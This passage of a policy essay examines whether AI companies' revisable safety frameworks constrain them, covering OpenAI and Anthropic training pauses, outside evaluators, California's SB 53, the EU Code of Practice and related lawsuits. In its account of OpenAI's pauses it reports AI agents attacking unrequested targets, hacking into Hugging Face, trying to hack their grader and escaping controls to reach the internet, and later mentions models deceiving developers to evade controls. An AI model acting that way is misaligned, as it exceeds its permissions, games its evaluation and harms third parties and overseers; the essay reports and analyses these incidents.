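Suppose delaying a model would earn a company trust worth 3 but lose it 5 in sales. A careful company also values avoiding the harm an unready model might do, say at 4, so it gains 2 by delaying. A racer, which ignores that harm, would lose 2 by delaying, so it releases the model. Anyone who sees a company delay can then conclude that it is careful. But if the delay lost only 2 in sales, the racer would delay too. It would also delay if a recent accident had frightened customers and officials enough to make the trust worth 6. Outsiders therefore learn less from a pause that loses few sales, or from one that comes when everybody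 is demanding it.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways a leader can make a signal costly. He ties his hands by doing something that will hurt him if he later backs down, such as making a threat in front of voters. He sinks costs by spending something he can't get back whatever he does next, such as the money to mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this brings a greater risk of war.

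*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied the distinction to AI. It added instalment costs, which the sender bears for as long as it keeps the commitment, and reducible costs, which the sender bears at the start but may recover later. One of its examples was Anthropic's decision to give up early revenue by holding back its first chatbot until another company had released a similar one.

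If a company delays a training run by six weeks, outsiders learn something about what its managers value, but the managers have no more reason than before to accept a seventh week of delay. A public commitment to keep waiting would give them a reason, provided that people would notice and object if they broke it.

### OpenAI's restrictions, pauses and shelved model

OpenAI's restrictions on its model GPT-6 Astra are the case where a published policy most plausibly affected what a company did, because OpenAI's framework called for a halt at the Critical cyber level. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that on 7 August the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not meet tighter controls. It confirmed the level on 1 September and began releasing the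 model two days later, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities.

So if the rule did cause a halt, the halt began before OpenAI confirmed that the rule applied, and OpenAI decided when it ended. The restriction on customers is easier to check, because anyone with access to the public version can ask it for help with hacking and see whether it refuses. The restriction probably cost OpenAI some business with security firms, though the company plans to widen access.

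The August training pause had a different origin. In July OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. On 18 August OpenAI said it had imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its newest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

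In September OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models, after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Later that month it halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. They seem to have had more success than the team that asked for its promised computing power in 2023.

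These three decisions were responses to how models had behaved, whereas OpenAI's thresholds are based on capability. The framework could still be read as requiring the September pause. If a model at the Critical level can evade its safeguards, the safeguards arguably don't meet the Critical standard, and the halt should resume. But OpenAI would also decide whether they meet it.

By then OpenAI also had more to gain from visible caution than it had in the spring. Agents that escape their test environment endanger the company itself, and they had brought OpenAI legal trouble. California sued it in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company intent on racing its rivals might well have paused in the same position. Companies don't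 always disclose incidents unprompted, though. In September Google disclosed that its model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked, according to KTVU.

Outsiders know about the two training pauses mostly because OpenAI announced them. They can't see whether staff and computers stood idle or moved to other work, so they can't tell how much the pauses cost. The shelved release is easier to confirm because anyone can see whether a model is on sale.

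### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training its next model, the first stage of building it, from November until at least January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei called the delays "costly", Scripps News reports.

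Any estimate of how much progress Anthropic lost is rough. If its models are now improving about twice as fast as before, losing six weeks means losing about twelve weeks of progress at the old pace. The true loss is smaller, because work on existing models continued, and the company released new versions of two of them on 9 November. The delay also brought benefits. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, planned to move more than 100 others, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Some of this work also protects the company's own property.

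Anthropic chose to delay a new base model when, on its own account, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) did not yet require it to. The RSP's remaining commitments to delay apply only past the AI research threshold, which Anthropic did not say it had met until 10 November. Its prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" to the model, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes the measures as "voluntary and unilateral" steps that he hopes to formalise over time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says he presented them as experiments, not permanent commitments.

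Tech Trenches, a critical blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. That is a fair point about how long the delay is and whether it was ever going to be shorter. It is a weaker reason to doubt that there was a delay at all because, as the blog concedes, a company that makes a false statement in a prospectus risks being sued. The share price rose by about 8% on the morning of the announcement, but that is little help here, because a large index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy.

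The same post points to a longer delay. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic began holding back this valuable model in the same month that it dropped most of its written commitment to pause.

The 14-day wait is a smaller step. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. If a company trained a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would still let it use the newest model to develop the next one for 76 days, and it could keep using the previous model during the wait. With a 90-day wait, the top of the 60-to-90-day range that Amodei wants legislators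 to impose, the company could not use a model to develop its immediate successor at all.

Anthropic's wait also exempts safety and security research, and the company decides which projects count. The pledge is still specific enough to constrain the company slightly. Like xAI's honesty limit, it sets a number, in this case 14 days, and anyone with access to the records could easily see a breach. Few outsiders have that access, but the September pledges were supposed to give it to some of them.

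### The promise to admit outside evaluators

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The promises were new, public and easy to compare with what the companies did next. Keeping them also requires a company to give up some secrecy for as long as the evaluators stay, which a training delay does not.

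Anthropic took 33 days to start giving METR employee-level access, which it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

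These terms followed a Reuters report earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Other evaluators got less favorable terms than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators.

METR published two reports about Anthropic on 5 November, but they do not show how well the new arrangement works. METR did the work for them between 12 August and 29 October (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026), so it began a month before the pledge. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, called that work separate from the embedded evaluators in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty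 and colleagues, 2026), a third METR publication that month, drew on tests of public models.

METR's earlier *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of what to expect. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

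METR went further than Anthropic's own documents had when it called it plausible that the July models were past the AI research threshold. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed it. Five days after METR's reports, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. METR's review may not have prompted the statement, since McCandlish had already promised an account of where the company stood against the RSP. But after the review, it would have been awkward for Anthropic to keep saying that it had not met the threshold.

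OpenAI took 65 days and delivered less. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR had proposed. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers.

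In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal chat. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

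In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but judged that it did not meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement the company signed later in September, without mentioning the pledge. If he is right, OpenAI replaced a stronger promise with a weaker one, and no changelog records the switch because Altman's promise was never part of a framework. Mowshowitz later wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

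### Whether the commitments or the managers held the companies back

These events give some support to the view that revisable commitments are worth something. Hermle and Leicht expected investors to punish restraint, but investors bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares after it disclosed its delay in its prospectus. Two companies gave up weeks or months of progress when no outsider could have made them do so, and at least one of them did it without an accident prompting the decision.

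A sceptic would answer that almost none of this restraint came from the companies' written commitments. Incidents prompted most of what OpenAI did, and Anthropic's managers chose to delay when their own policy did not require it. The delay reflects well on the people running Anthropic in 2026, but outsiders can infer much less from it about what the company would do under a different chief executive, or under the same one if a rival took the lead.

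The sceptic has the stronger case for now, though the written commitments may have had effects that are hard to see. OpenAI's published framework may have made it easier for its researchers to object to GPT-6.1, much as Karnofsky says the RSP helped people at Anthropic resist weaker filters.

More pauses after serious incidents won't settle whether written commitments constrain companies or only their managers' judgement does. If you think the two are equally likely, and such a pause has a 90% chance of happening either way, seeing one should leave you at 50%. It would be more informative if a company stopped because a rule it had already published required it to, with no incident to explain the decision and a rival about to overtake it. If that has a 50% chance when written commitments constrain companies and a 10% chance when they don't, seeing it should raise your probability that they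 do to about 83%.

Anthropic's policy could soon provide such a case. Now that the company has met its AI research threshold, its commitment to delay applies if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. If Anthropic found that it had such a lead and slowed down, citing the commitment, even though its managers plainly preferred to go on, the commitment would have constrained it. The sceptic's argument would be stronger if Anthropic rewrote the appendix, or if it decided that its lead was too small and METR could not confirm this.

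Outsiders would also need to know what the managers wanted, and access to staff matters most for learning that. METR's interviews at Anthropic could reveal whether people cited the policy when they argued about a delay. At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

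## What regulators and the public can rely on

A company can change its safety framework at any time, which makes it hard for lawmakers to hold the company to it. The law can require a company to follow its current framework, announce any changes and tell the truth about both. It can also set a minimum standard that companies cannot remove by rewriting their frameworks. California has mostly regulated the text that each company chooses to write, while the European Union has gone further towards setting a minimum.

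### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies in full to "large frontier developers". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines these as companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million the year before. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for their most capable models.

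The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the dangers of using models internally. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

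The words "comply with" turn a company's own promises into legal duties. If a company promises in its framework to get outside testing before every release and then skips it, it breaks the law even if the model harms nobody. But if it writes only that it "will consider" outside testing, it can comply by doing very little.

The company also chooses which document these duties apply to. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect. That framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) remains voluntary. So when Anthropic dropped most of the RSP's pause commitment in February 2026, it probably wasn't changing anything SB 53 required it to follow. An official could argue that the RSP is also a framework under the law, which defines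 the term broadly, but no court has decided the question.

A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. The company could start following a weaker rule on 1 June and tell the public on 30 June, so someone reading the framework on its website can't be sure it is up to date. Anthropic's own rule for the RSP is stricter because it requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

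SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages that risk, and whether the company follows its framework. So if Anthropic falsely claimed that it was keeping the safeguards in the RSP, the claim could be illegal even if the RSP is not its legal framework. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but the duty to comply with the framework has no such exception.

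The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a company that left a required filter off for a month might have committed one violation or many. Publicity and an investigation would probably worry a company more than the fine.

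SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but it defines these incidents narrowly. They include, for example, loss of control that causes death or injury, and catastrophic harm, which generally means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Constantin (2026), citing Politico, reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents triggered none of the law's disclosure rules. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation too.

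The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will not see them. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of them each year.

### One promise under three sets of rules

Suppose a company's framework promises that independent experts will test every new model before release, but the testing would take six weeks and a rival is about to launch a competing product. Skipping the tests while the promise stands would be a breach. The company could instead make a properly announced rewrite by deleting the promise and publishing the new text with its reasons, and then release the model without the tests.

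| Rules | Breach | Properly announced rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A penalty of up to $1 million | Legal if the company publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Legal on much the same terms as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | Evidence that the company isn't meeting its duties under the EU's AI Act, which can lead to large fines | The regulator must receive the new text, and the Code's own testing requirement still applies |

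New York rewrote much of its RAISE Act to match California's SB 53. The act adds an office within the state's financial regulator and requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Like California, New York punishes a company for breaking its safety commitments but lets it withdraw them.

Under SB 53, the public would still learn something about the rewrite. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Readers could therefore learn on the day of release that no independent evaluator had tested the model, but might not learn for up to 30 days that the company had changed its rule.

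Companies sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI voluntarily, and following it helps them show that they meet the AI Act's binding duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Signatories must keep a changelog that explains how and why they changed their framework. They must also give the unredacted text to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it. The regulator therefore gets more information than it would in California, but the public may get less because it may see only a summary.

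The Code also requires frameworks to be at least state of the art, and it generally expects independent evaluators to test a company's models. A company that deleted this promise from its own framework would therefore still have to arrange the tests. A company can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did, but it must then show in some other way that it meets the AI Act. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

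The Code leaves a great deal to judgement. "State of the art" depends partly on what other developers do, so the standard could fall if several of them weakened their frameworks together. The AI Office would then have to argue that they were all doing less than the law requires.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The Midas Project made the first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. The watchdog group, which tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model rated High for cybersecurity.

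OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It argued that the framework, whose wording it called ambiguous, required these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Indirect tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own.

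OpenAI had set out its reading in the safety report that accompanied the model. If that reading was a clarification, as OpenAI said, SB 53 probably required nothing more, but if it changed the rule, OpenAI should have published a modified framework and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not say who should decide, before a release, whether a company has clarified its framework or changed it, or how to read an unclear framework. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a similar rule for safety frameworks would give companies a reason to write clearly.

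The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty or court ruling over the release has become public. The allegation may have failed on its merits, or the office may have decided that a fine of up to $1 million was not worth a long argument about wording. Outsiders can't tell which, so the case has not yet clarified what a company must do when its framework is unclear.

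Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought that OpenAI should have either admitted that it hadn't followed its plan or updated the plan before the release. OpenAI could legally have updated the plan first and then released the same model with the same safeguards.

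### Laws against misleading the public

Whatever their frameworks contain, companies also have to obey older laws against deceiving people. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI under two older kinds of law. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, one claim alleges unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community.

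The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI in fact missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI can rewrite those policies now, but doing so won't change what it told the public in the spring.

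The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. In a 1973 case against the company Jayhill, California's highest court counted one violation for each person misled. If a court did the same for 100,000 customers, the penalty would be $250 million per defendant, far more than SB 53's penalty for a single breach. Judges have wide discretion over such sums, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

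The nuisance claim does not depend on any promise, so a company that had never published a safety framework could still face one if its tests endangered other people's computers.

Private groups are also suing under the unfair competition law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask a court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct at issue, which is hard when the catastrophe they fear has not happened.

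Breaking a safety commitment can be deceptive because it makes a current claim false, but an honest revision is harder to challenge. A company that sincerely promised in 2023 to pause and changed its mind in 2026 did not lie in 2023. To show deception, a plaintiff would have to prove that the company never intended to keep the promise, or that it kept encouraging people to rely on the promise after deciding to drop it.

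The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, challenged a company's change to its privacy policy in a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses. The policy had promised not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 Gateway began renting the information to marketers, including the sex and age range of customers' children. A couple of months later it rewrote the policy to allow this and applied the new version to information it had already collected.

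The FTC alleged that the original rentals were deceptive and that applying the new policy to old customers was unfair. Gateway settled, gave up the $4,608 it had earned, and agreed to get customers' consent before applying such a change to their old information. In 2024 FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly loosening their terms to use customers' data for training could likewise be unfair or deceptive.

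Gateway could change its rules for future customers but not for people who had already handed over their information. That limit works well for data because each customer gave the company something identifiable under the old promise. A commitment to pause development involves no such exchange. An engineer may have taken a job, or a customer may have chosen a product, because of the commitment, but the FTC would struggle to show that changing it caused them a substantial loss. Most of the people a dangerous model could hurt never dealt with the company.

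### What investors can claim

Investors can sue over false statements that affect the price of their shares, but courts often dismiss general statements about ethics as too vague. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued the insurer Cigna after regulators temporarily stopped it from enrolling new customers in its Medicare plans because of serious compliance failures. The shareholders cited Cigna's code of ethics, which stressed integrity, and its annual reports, which said it had policies and procedures for obeying the law. A federal appeals court held that a reasonable investor would not rely on such generic statements.

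The same court reached the opposite result in 2014, in a case against JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels. The company had told investors about its pollution equipment and the teams that monitored waste around the clock, but not that it was failing to prevent serious pollution. The court allowed the suit to go ahead because the detailed description could reassure an investor that the company had the problem under control.

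Under securities law, it is fairly safe for an AI company to say "we take safety seriously" but not to say "we test every model for its ability to build weapons before release." Precise frameworks carry more legal weight than vague ones, but this also gives companies another reason to be vague.

Securities law may already have made Anthropic more candid. Anyone who bought shares in its November 2026 stock-market debut can sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. In the weeks before the sale, Anthropic amended the filing twice to disclose that its research had accelerated and that it had met its AI research threshold. The risk of lawsuits gave its lawyers good reason to want those corrections, whatever the RSP required.

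Securities law protects people who lose money on shares, but a weaker safety policy might raise the share price. A company can also warn investors that its policies may change, which makes it harder to call a later change deceptive.

### Undertakings to two attorneys general, and the White House accord

OpenAI accepted a stronger constraint in October 2025, when it wanted to restructure its business. A charity controls OpenAI. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court to oppose the plan. MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) reports that in September they had warned that safety was "mandated by OpenAI’s charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it.

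In return for their not opposing the plan, OpenAI gave undertakings about who would make safety decisions. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop the release of a model, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

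OpenAI can't remove the committee's powers at will, because officials outside the company can object. The powers would also remain if OpenAI rewrote its framework. Even if the chief executive raised every threshold, the committee could still stop a release.

But the undertakings protect the committee's power, not the thresholds, and the committee's members must be willing to use that power. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, thinks the terms were too weak. In a May 2026 press release (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*), it urged California's attorney general to revisit them in light of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit. Any binding commitment also depends on the official who enforces it, who may lose interest, lose an election or lack the staff to check compliance. California has at least started to add expertise. Mediafax's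 *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reports that the attorney general's office is setting up an AI oversight programme and has told OpenAI that it is still watching how the company keeps its products safe.

No official can enforce the accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, though President Trump called it morally binding. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google voluntarily agreed to "robust internal controls". The accord also covers outside auditors and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' report of the signing.

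Some companies may keep the accord because they made it in front of a president who could embarrass them. But a company that wanted to leave would lose little if the president had lost interest or preferred faster development. OpenAI has already presented its arrangement with outside assessors as fulfilling the accord, so someone unaware of Altman's more demanding pledge would think the company had kept its word.

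### What a regulator can do with a revisable commitment

Regulators can use a commitment as evidence of what is feasible. If a company has run filters against biological misuse for a year, it can't easily argue that the filters are impossible or would ruin it, even if it later deletes the promise to run them. Regulators should therefore record what companies do and what it costs them. But a safeguard that a company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford might ruin a smaller one, and a company's failure to meet a goal doesn't prove that nobody could meet it.

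Courts can use the same evidence when someone sues a company for negligence. Wildeford explains that judges often decide what counts as reasonable care by looking at what similar companies do, so a widespread voluntary practice can become a standard for firms that never promised anything. Companies could lower this standard by weakening their practices together, but American courts have long been able to require more than common practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Most tugs did not carry reliable radios, but the court held the owners responsible because a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires.

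A regulator can also treat a framework as the first draft of a rule. Wildeford points to aviation, where airlines voluntarily adopted safety practices that later became the basis for federal regulation. Similarly, California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had established frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

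Copying a commitment into law works best when the rule applies to every company and doesn't depend on what each company has written. SB 53 requires companies to have a framework but lets them decide what it contains, and Anthropic responded with a legal document that is less detailed than the voluntary one it keeps alongside it. If the law required every developer to keep filters of a certain strength on models that could help make biological weapons, neither document would matter much for that purpose.

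Legislators may struggle to write such rules. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks the technology is changing too fast for legislators to keep up and sees SB 53's flexibility as a strength. Gallagher suggests copying American accounting, where a specialist nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to work out how to achieve them. No such system exists, and its designers would have to stop companies from choosing the most lenient body.

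A smaller reform would let a company keep writing its own commitments but slow down any weakening of them. The law could require 60 days' notice before a looser rule took effect, while letting a company tighten its rules immediately. This would give a regulator time to respond. But a company could promise less at the start, so the law would also need to set a minimum.

### Whether commitments delay the law

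Sometimes a regulator should disregard a commitment, especially when a company offers it as a reason not to legislate. The risk is that it delays rules that would prevent more harm. Suppose, hypothetically, that binding rules would prevent 100 units of harm a year and voluntary frameworks would prevent 30. If the rules arrive after two years and there are no frameworks, they prevent 400 units over six years. If the frameworks lead legislators to wait four years instead, the total falls to 320. The frameworks would have to prevent more than 50 units a year to make up for that delay. If they caused no delay, the total would be 460, so they would be worth having.

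Frameworks may also lead to better rules, because legislators can see which tests worked and which were a waste of time. But Wildeford doubts that regulators will have decades to learn about AI, as they did with aviation, and after a large enough disaster it would be too late to write the rules.

It is hard to tell how much AI companies' commitments have delayed legislation, because nobody knows what legislators would have done without them. After the Hugging Face attack, the companies did not present their frameworks as a sufficient answer, and OpenAI asked California for a stronger law. But a company that asks for regulation can still try to influence how strict it is.

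Politico published a confidential draft of a federal law that Anthropic had proposed and been discussing with congressional staff, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). Under the draft, the Department of Commerce could ask a federal court to block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and the potential harm exceeded $1 billion or included death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model on their own authority. The draft also limited the states' power to regulate AI and let developers pay their own evaluators, with no common licensing standard.

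Critics said the draft was weaker than the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill already in Congress. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, thought the draft did too little to protect the public. But David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, objected that it would cover too many companies and hurt start-ups. On 18 October Anthropic's head of federal policy admitted that the wording on state laws was not precise enough. He promised to revise it, reconsider the risk thresholds and propose safeguards against companies choosing the most lenient auditor.

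Even a narrow power to block a model would have one advantage over SB 53. A court would judge how dangerous the model was, so a company could not avoid the law by rewriting its own framework. But the draft's test would be hard to meet in time, because a developer that knew its model might help someone make a weapon could still argue that no attack was imminent.

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws and proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks, Gallagher reports. A bipartisan group of attorneys general, including California's, urged Congress in September to regulate large AI models and their developers, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

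The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that Newsom, when he signed the law, described it as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, a company could break its own safety framework without breaking SB 53, and the public would again have to rely mainly on older laws against deception and nuisance.
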